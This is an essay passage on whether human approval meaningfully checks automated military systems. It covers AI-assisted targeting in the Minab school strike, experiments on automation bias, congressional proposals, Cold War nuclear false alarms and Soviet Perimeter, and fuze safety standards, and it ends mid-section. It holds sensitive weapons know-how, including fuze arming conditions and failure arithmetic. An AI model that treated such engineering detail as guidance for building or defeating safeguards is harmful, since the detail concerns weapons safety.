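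The best-documented failure is that the target database was not updated. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several more times but never updated the database. As on Gettysburg, someone had the right information, but it did not reach the people deciding whether to fire.

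Accounts of AI's part in the strike disagree. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. In their account, the base was probably on a military target list built over decades, and AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported officials' description of the Pentagon investigators' findings. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the failures they listed included heavy reliance on AI, old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

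Both accounts could be true. Maven may have taken the site from the old list and ranked it for the first day's strikes without any image model examining the school. There is no public evidence that Claude picked the school. No one has established how long the approver looked at the file, or whether CENTCOM carried out "target vetting", an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.

It is also unclear whether slower planning would have saved the school, because a planner with a week and the same database entry could have approved the same coordinates. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), blames both the people who failed to update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

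### An approver who sees only the software's selection

Suppose an approver opens a file on a building. It contains a seven-year-old satellite picture, the label "naval facility" from the target database, and a one-page summary that a language model wrote from the same database. The three items agree, but they amount to one old observation. The approver can still refuse, so the separation of authority is intact, but nothing in the file gives a reason to refuse.

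Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight may be illusory when the human relies on the same inputs as the machine. Shared inputs couple parts of a system that are separate on paper. For a similar reason, two Patriot batteries both showed the same false missile in 2003.

The approver also can't see what the software left out. According to ARI, Maven's early image models were trained mainly on images of Afghanistan and were little use in Ukraine in 2022 until developers added images taken there. An approver who saw only the models' proposals would have had trouble noticing how many vehicles they missed.

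Time makes this worse. If the software proposes 300 targets in a ten-hour shift and one person approves them, that person has 600 minutes, or two minutes for each target with no breaks. Suppose that nine of the 300 are wrong. In two minutes the approver can read the file, which catches one wrong target in ten. With eight minutes, there is time to compare a new satellite image with an old one, which catches half. With 16 minutes the approver can also search public maps and listings for schools and clinics, which catches eight in ten. These catch rates are invented, but the times follow from the number of staff:

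| Approvers on the shift | Minutes per target | Check they have time for | Wrong targets approved, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Read the file | 8.1 |
| 4 | 8 | Compare new and old images | 4.5 |
| 8 | 16 | Also search maps and listings | 1.8 |

A single approver who spent 15 minutes on each target would clear 40 in ten hours and leave 260 waiting. Few commanders would accept that backlog in the first days of a war.

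Software can give people more time to analyse each target only if staff aren't cut too far. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Imagine that the 2003 team of 2,000 and the Maven team of 20 each had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, with everyone working ten hours. The 2003 team would have 20 hours of labour per target, of which 3% is 36 minutes of analysis. The Maven team would have 12 minutes per target even if the software did all the collecting. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. That can be right only if commanders use some of the saved labour for checking, and a hundredfold cut in staff leaves little labour for that.

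Nobody has published how long approvals took in the Iran war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. Approval times can't be reliably estimated from the number of strikes, because fixed targets go through legal review long before a war, and Albergotti describes a further human check 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

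The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the number of people whose job was to look for civilians. In 2025 it ended a programme that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day would have 36 seconds for each, while ten people sharing the work would have six minutes.

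### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments suggest that approvers would miss errors even with more time, because people look less for problems that a computer might fail to flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that flagged problems and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed the same events 3% of the time.

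Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could move them from too little trust to too much. But the participants were members of the public, not trained analysts, and no lives were at stake.

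*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, judged whether a particular image showed an enemy and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

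Training in AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They averaged 73% and the others 85%, although all were free to ignore the advice. Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to trust their system, would probably have done worse.

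One common remedy is to make approvers judge an image before they see the software's label. Holbrook's participants did this and still deferred to the label. A stricter procedure would lock in the approver's first answer and send every disagreement to another person with a different source, such as a fresh photograph. This would take longer only for the disputed targets.

### The case for putting judgment in the software

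Human approval may be the wrong safeguard if people give way so easily. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because the person is tired, rushed and short of information. He imagines a war zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers judge each white van by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro says engineers can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that a frightened soldier is unlikely to do better than the model in a situation too new for it.

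He also argues that commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against dead civilians. Let *p* be the probability that the van is hostile, *H* the harm of hitting a civilian van and *M* the harm of letting a hostile one go. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H* from attacking and *p* × *M* from holding fire, so attacking is the lesser harm only when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *M*). If commanders judge *H* to be nine times *M*, the threshold is 90%. Software would apply that threshold to every van, while a soldier might fire at 60% the day after an ambush and wait for 99% after a scandal. People would monitor the whole system for signs of failure instead of approving each shot.

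The argument is persuasive about consistency, but it depends on *p* being right. If a stale database entry labeled a school as a naval base, *p* would be close to one, and the software would correctly apply the 90% rule to a wrong number. Santoro's objection is to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". A person with a recent photograph or a local map has information the system lacks, and so does a second piece of software that uses different data.

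Some of the judgment missing at Minab would have been easy to program. A rule could hold any fixed target whose newest image is more than a year old. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the school was seven years old, so the rule would have held that target. The rule would have to use the image's date, not the date of the last review, because people reviewed the building repeatedly without correcting its entry. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

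There is little evidence yet that such software saves civilians in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the military's early use of AI in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the military introduced it, though other changes in the campaign could have been the cause. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

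### Proposals in Congress

ARI's proposed five-second minimum applies only to autonomous engagements. If a person made the final decision at Minab, as retired general David Petraeus believes, the minimum would not have applied there. Even if Congress extended it to software like Maven, one person could lawfully approve 300 targets in 25 minutes.

ARI chose five seconds because people build almost no understanding of a scene in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. One study it cites, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), showed 34 people traffic videos lasting from one to 20 seconds and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. Their accuracy levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20. Working out whether a building is a school is harder than remembering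 where a car was. ARI accepts that five seconds is a bare minimum, and useless without training and a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation. The rule could still help with a drone or gun that would otherwise fire immediately, though commanders could waive it by notifying Congress.

The proposal that has got furthest is an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added it to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would write the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, into law and so limit how far the update ordered by the White House could loosen it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. Kelly voted against the bill, partly because of its cost. The amendment will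 have legal force only if it stays in the bill through both chambers and the bill becomes law.

The committee's text draws mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial parts from one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text would require that people can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind each target. It would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills on military AI at about the same time.

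The records would let investigators trace, after a strike like Minab, which entry put a school on the list and what the approver had seen, but they would not prevent the strike. A person with the power to stop a system is "on the loop", and the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, similarly complains in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute. DiNapoli would replace it with a test of meaningful human control that also covers how people develop a system. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

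The bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The office could test the approvers as well as the software. Airport security managers insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and testers could put files on known schools and clinics into a simulated approval queue. The human gate would be effective at that pace of work if approvers rejected 45 of 50 such files, but if they rejected five, commanders would have to slow the queue, add staff or give approvers better sources.

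## Nuclear warning: keeping detection apart from launch

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons may have only minutes, far less time than the planners who used Maven had, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. The United States therefore keeps detecting an attack separate from responding to it. Between 1979 and 1983, false alarms tested such separation in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Someone rejected the alarm each time, though not always for a reason that would work again.

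### From a satellite's report to a launch order

Satellites and ground radars send their reports to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, where officers judge whether they show an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, describes the three levels of conference that could follow at the time. Duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the threat still looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders, who could take steps to protect their forces. Only the third level, a "missile attack conference", included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats, or nearly two a week, and four threat assessment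 conferences, but no one had ever called a missile attack conference.

Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the Congressional Research Service explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president picks a prepared plan and proves their identity with codes from a card they carry. The Pentagon and Strategic Command then pass the order to the forces. In an underground missile control centre, two officers check that the order is authentic and must turn their launch keys together.

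False alarms have to be caught before the president's decision, at the gates that test whether the attack is real. Later gates mostly test whether the order is genuine. Two officers with keys can stop a forged order or a rogue colleague, but they can't stop a genuine order based on a false warning, because they don't have the sensor data.

Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether the command that assesses an attack should also manage the response. Nobody they spoke to favoured combining the two jobs, though the question had received almost no formal study. The senators recommended keeping the jobs separate, but they also complained that the Air Force had split the warning system's upkeep among several commands. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, similarly blamed fragmented management for computers that were years late and inadequate. Dividing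 responsibility for maintaining a system can leave nobody in charge of fixing it, even though separating assessment from response can catch errors.

### Two kinds of evidence

US warning relies on dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as using two independent sources based on different physical principles. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's burning motor, and minutes later a radar detects radio waves bouncing off the missile. The same thing will rarely fool both. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and generated a report of a missile attack. A heat-detecting satellite would not have confirmed that report, because the moon gives off no rocket flame. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 lacked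 this protection because they used the same kind of radar.

Waiting for the second source leaves less time to decide. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In the 1970s, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and radars like the one in Greenland gave about 15, so waiting for the radar took 10 to 15 minutes. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time. After allowing for the other steps, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. China now faces the same problem because it is developing a force that could strike back before incoming warheads explode. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this increases the danger from false signals.

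Two independent sensors also lose much of their value if one computer processes both. NORAD's computers analysed the warning data and sent the results to the other three command posts: the Pentagon, its backup site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. But the system's designers had also connected the satellites and a radar that watched for submarine missiles directly to those posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's results with what the sensors had detected.

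### The false alarms

| Date | What the screens showed | What contradicted it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Doubts within 1 minute, rejected after 6 to 8 |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | Sensors and NORAD's own screens showed nothing | Doubts within minutes, bomber alert over after 33 |
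| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles | The same | NORAD rejected it after about 2 minutes, alert over after 17 |
| 26 September 1983 | 5 missiles | A Soviet duty officer's judgment, then radars | Officer rejected it after about 5 minutes and was sure after 23 |

In November 1979, a simulated attack that NORAD used to test its computers appeared on its live warning display. The simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the sensor data did not support it. Brown says the conference assessing the alarm rejected it in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight.

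By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that four months of tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and that the cause might have been a person, a computer or both. The Air Force could prevent a repeat without knowing the cause, and it spent $16 million on a separate test site so that simulated attacks no longer ran on the live system.

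The June 1980 alarms came from a safety feature, the messages NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to prove that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A worn-out 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so its officers saw no missiles and could not see what they were sending.

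According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines less than two minutes after the first false display on 3 June. It acted on doubtful data because bombers on the ground would be easy targets. The missile counts differed between command posts and made no sense. At one point the Pentagon's screens showed 220 missiles, all listed as having already landed.

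Robert Gates, later defense secretary, described a false alarm that nearly reached the president. A call woke National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was convinced that the country had to retaliate and was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates dated this to November 1979, but the hour and the rising numbers fit 3 June 1980 better. In either case, Brzezinski had no reason of his own to doubt the alarm and relied on people closer to the sensors to check it and tell him in time.

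In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported one US missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Radars could not confirm or rule out the attack for several more minutes, until the missiles would have risen above their horizon. Petrov reported a malfunction anyway. He said in later interviews that he did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

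Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and some historians doubt that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite warnings alone. But his reasoning was weaker protection than the American sensor checks. It would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack that everyone expected, and it could have led him to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at the leadership. He also said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on as real. A system that treated the computer's confidence rating as sufficient would have passed it on regardless of who was on duty.

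### Perimeter and the fear of answering too late

The case for coupling warning more closely to launch is that a slow response may never happen. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could kill them and cut their communications before anyone ordered a reply. In the 1980s they built Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as able to launch a semi-automatic strike under specified conditions, including nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers deep in a bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, the leadership also had to activate the system in a crisis.

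Perimeter still had a human gate, but it is unclear whether the officers could use their own judgment or had orders to fire once the conditions were met. If they had such orders, their consent would have been close to a formality. It is also unclear how the system has changed since the Cold War. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, but Moscow has not released the records that would show how it had changed by then.

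Perimeter was meant to make it more likely that a launch order would get through after an attack had killed the leaders. The number of weapons a country can still launch after a surprise attack is roughly *N* × *s* × *q*, where *N* is the number it started with, *s* is the share that survive and *q* is the chance that a launch order reaches them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 weapons and 30% survive. If the attack has killed the leaders and *q* is only 10%, the attacker can expect about 30 weapons in return. Perimeter might raise *q* to 80%, and the expected reply to 240. An enemy might be tempted to strike the leadership because doing so lowers *q*, and a system like Perimeter would make such a strike less attractive by keeping *q* high.

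Launching before the enemy's missiles land would make all 1,000 available, but it would mean relying on the warning being correct. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system reduced the pressure to launch early by automating the response to an attack. He reasoned that leaders who knew a reply would follow even if they died could wait when an alarm was doubtful.

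That argument depends on Perimeter's conditions being hard to meet by mistake. Requiring several conditions is safer than requiring one, but they may not be independent. One accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow during a crisis could set off the sensors and cut off the leadership at the same time. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American president who did not know about it.

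The United States puts more effort into raising *s*, the share of weapons that survive. Its submarines are hard to find, its bombers can leave their bases early, and aircraft can relay orders if the ground command posts are destroyed. A president can therefore wait for better information and still retaliate. But the United States has also kept the option to launch promptly. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of this option say the time pressure could start a war by accident. Supporters reply that the president is free to delay, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

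### Do more safeguards make accidents less likely?

Brown and the two senators thought the false alarms showed that the system worked, because people had caught the computers' mistakes. Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which applied Perrow's accident theory to accidents and near misses in US nuclear forces. He argued that backups add parts that can fail and may share a hidden weakness, and that people who feel protected by them may take more risks.

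Sagan's best example is the B-52 patrol that SAC kept near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a safeguard. If SAC lost contact with the radar, the bomber could check whether the cause was a broken line or a Soviet attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the radar with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, SAC could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together and detected a nuclear blast, the same evidence it would expect from an attack.

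The June 1980 alarms fit the argument. The false numbers came from a message meant to check the communication lines. A Pentagon officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the conference automatically started protective measures, and a Pacific airborne command post took off. After that alarm, engineers added software to catch the error. Three days later, they ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, the new software missed it, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again.

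Starting the engines is also a safeguard because it gives the bombers a chance to escape, but Soviet officers could mistake it for preparation for an attack. When reporters asked whether one side's alert could set off the other's, an unnamed US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Sagan pointed out that false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

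The reply to Perrow comes from research on "high-reliability organisations". In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US aircraft carriers. These had very few disasters, though by Perrow's theory they should have had them often. The researchers credited constant training, leaders who put safety first, and people who checked each other's work. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor who sees a danger is allowed and expected to stop landings. The Berkeley group argued that backups can work when the organisation encourages people to report and correct errors, though they never claimed that accidents were impossible.

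Both sides can find support in the nuclear record, partly because it is so short. US officers handled all four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 correctly, but a system that failed one time in five would still have a 41% chance of handling four in a row correctly. Nuclear forces also cannot learn from their worst failure as an airline learns from a crash, and secrecy makes learning harder. They get no practice with a real nuclear attack, unlike the carrier crews studied by the Berkeley group, who practised their real job every day.

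The details of the alarms suggest which safeguards are worth adding. The direct lines from the sensors helped every time, because they bypassed the computer that had failed. The software added after 3 June did not help, because it was part of the faulty system. The later fixes were better. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its own officers a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This comparison makes a needless alert less likely, but in a real attack it would use up some of the few minutes the bombers have to escape.

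### Policy on AI and nuclear launch

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France have made a similar commitment. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly has since quoted that statement in a resolution and urged other countries to match it.

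The wording of the US, British and French promise covers the information that leads to a decision, so it applies to warning as well as launch. The US–China wording covers only the decision itself, so it would allow an AI to collect the data, assess the attack and recommend a response, provided a person gave the order.

Congress stated as policy in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a launch requires "positive human actions". The Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop in October 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*. At about the same time, it and Russia opposed a UN measure on AI in nuclear command. A General Assembly committee still approved the measure by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions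 on Military Use of AI*. The bill that would bar AI from any US decision to launch is not yet law.

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons, but involvement is a weaker condition than control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow an AI that launches by itself, but have made no formal commitments to renounce one.

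The nearer prospect is AI in the warning system. General Anthony Cotton, the former head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person in the loop. The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information to decision-makers. For example, AI might have noticed in seconds that no sensor supported the numbers on SAC's screens. But if one AI combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in that AI could distort what officers learned from both sources. Officers would still need to see each sensor's data by a route that bypassed the AI, and to have enough time to compare them.

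## Fuzes: two independent conditions before a weapon can arm

US nuclear warning relies on two kinds of evidence, and engineers apply the same idea in the fuze, the device that controls when a shell, bomb or missile explodes. A fuze must set off the explosive at the target and prevent it from going off in a warehouse, on a truck or just in front of the gun.

Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to go off by accident (Redington, 2024, *Proving Fuze Safety*). The requirement for two independent conditions before arming began with fuzes of the Second World War.

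### From the gun to the target

The main charge in a shell is hard to set off, so the fuze starts with a small detonator made of very sensitive explosive. The detonator's shock passes through less sensitive explosives to the main charge. Heat, static electricity or a knock can set off the detonator, so a traditional fuze has a metal barrier between the detonator and the other explosives. The fuze is *armed* once the barrier has moved far enough to let the shock through. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a US Navy guide, counts accidental arming as a safety failure even if nothing explodes, because any stray spark could then set off the warhead.

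Suppose a howitzer with a six-metre barrel fires a shell at 800 m/s, and two locks hold the barrier in the shell's fuze. The shell reaches that speed in about 15 thousandths of a second, at an average of about 5,400 times the acceleration of gravity. A small weight in the fuze lags behind, compresses its spring and opens the first lock. Grooves in the barrel turn the shell once every 3.1 metres, so it leaves the barrel spinning at about 260 turns a second. The spin throws a catch outwards, which opens the second lock. The barrier can now move, but clockwork slows it. If the crew is safe once the shell is 300 metres away, this arming delay has to last at least 0.375 seconds. When the shell hits the ground, a striker fires the detonator and the shock passes through to the main charge.

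An accident is unlikely to reproduce both conditions. One standard Army test drops the fuze 1.5 metres, so it lands at 5.4 m/s. The jolt may be violent, but it changes the fuze's speed by only a few metres per second, compared with 800 in the gun. It is too short to push the weight the required distance against its spring. Even if it did, the fuze still wouldn't arm, because a dropped shell isn't spinning.

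Janow's *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* defines the safe distance as the distance at which the launch crew has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with a 50% chance of breaking bare skin. Designers sometimes accept a shorter distance because a target left intact at close range may shoot back.

Many newer fuzes have no barrier. They contain only insensitive explosives, which need a sharp pulse of more than 500 volts to detonate, and switches block that voltage until after launch. At least one switch has to turn on and off continually to build up the charge, so it can't arm the fuze by jamming closed.

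### The requirements of MIL-STD-1316

The US standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. Its current version, Revision F, dates from 2017. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that work on Revision G has started. The standard requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. Different physical conditions, which engineers call environments, must enable them, and at least one feature must respond to a condition that occurs after the launch starts moving the weapon.

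The previous version, *MIL-STD-1316E*, sets out the permitted failure rates, and Redington gives the same figures for Revision F:

| Stage | Accidental arming | Accidental explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the shell leaves the barrel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

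The limit on arming is strictest before launch, when a weapon may spend 20 years near the people who store and move it. The limit is looser during launch, when the locks are supposed to open.

The standard also restricts single-point failures, in which one broken part arms the fuze. Fowler's example is a barrier that a spring pulls towards the armed position, with only one lock holding it back. The fuze must have no such weaknesses before the arming sequence starts. During the sequence it may have a few, but only briefly, near the end of the delay.

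Two locks are independent if the failure of one has no effect on the other. Locks that rely on the same housing are not independent, even if they look it on a drawing, because a crack in the housing can release both. Janow adds that a feature that measures acceleration and another that measures velocity don't count as sensing different environments. Velocity is accumulated acceleration, so whatever imitates one is likely to imitate the other.

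Fowler describes an electronic version of the same mistake. A fuze requires a 15-volt signal showing the intent to launch and a 10-volt signal showing the missile's first manoeuvre. If current leaks from the missile's 28-volt power supply into both input lines, the result is a common-cause failure in which the fuze reacts as though both events had happened, although the missile may still be in its crate.

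### The arithmetic of a shared cause

One reason to require two moderately good locks instead of one superb lock is that nobody can run enough tests to confirm that a lock is superb. As with Patriot's rare errors, confirming a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, while confirming one in 1,000 would take only about 3,000. According to Fowler, more than 175,000 of the Navy's Mark series of mechanical safety devices had entered service by 1999 without a safety failure, but that record alone only shows a rate below about one in 58,000, far short of confirming one in a million.

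Suppose a fuze has two safety features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the features are independent, the second fails in one of every 1,000 cases in which the first has failed, so the chance that both fail is one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each feature's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as the stray 28 volts. Call this share *β*. The joint failure rate becomes

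*β* × *p* + [(1 − *β*) × *p*]²

The first term, 0.05 × 0.001, is the chance that the shared cause occurs, or 50 in a million. It isn't multiplied by a second probability because one event defeats both features. The second term, 0.00095 squared, covers the other 95% of failures, which still have to coincide by chance, and comes to 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, so a small shared weakness makes both features about 50 times more likely to fail together than if they were fully independent.

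| Share of failures with a common cause | Both features fail, per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

More reliable parts help less when the features share a cause of failure. If each feature became ten times more reliable and *β* stayed at 5%, the joint failure rate would fall tenfold, to about five in a million, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the features were independent. Adding a third feature with the same weakness to the original two would leave the rate at 50 in a million. Getting close to one in a million requires finding and removing the shared cause.

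Assuming a higher failure rate for each part doesn't solve this either. Sauerlaender (2001), in *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices*, tells analysts to multiply the failure rates of electronic parts by five, because the published data may be too optimistic. Three independent switches that each fail once in 500 uses would then exactly meet the one-in-a-million limit, since (5 × 0.002)³ = 0.000001. But if 5% of the switches' failures shared a cause, that cause would make all three fail together about 100 times in a million uses, even without the factor of five.

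A manufacturing error can also be a shared cause of failure. Fowler recounts how a technician accidentally over-hardened a launch latch, which left cracks too small to see easily, and didn't report it. The latch broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed all the standard fuze tests. An error like that could weaken every latch in a batch, and both locks in a fuze if the same workshop treated them.

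Sauerlaender puts the chance of human error at no less than 1 in 100 for each action, and calls even that very optimistic. An operator's approval is therefore at least ten times as likely to fail as a safety feature that fails once in 1,000 uses. The operator's error can also have the same cause as the machine's, as when Patriot crews believed the system's incorrect labels.

### A guidance computer that reports the launch

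Lalbahadur's *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (2018), from the Army's fuze office, gives engineers a question that bears directly on unified designs. A missile receives a signal of intent to launch, and its cable disconnects one second later. Its guidance processor then signals to the fuze that an accelerometer has measured 10 g for eight seconds. The quiz asks why this is not a valid arming environment. One of the answers offered is that the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself.

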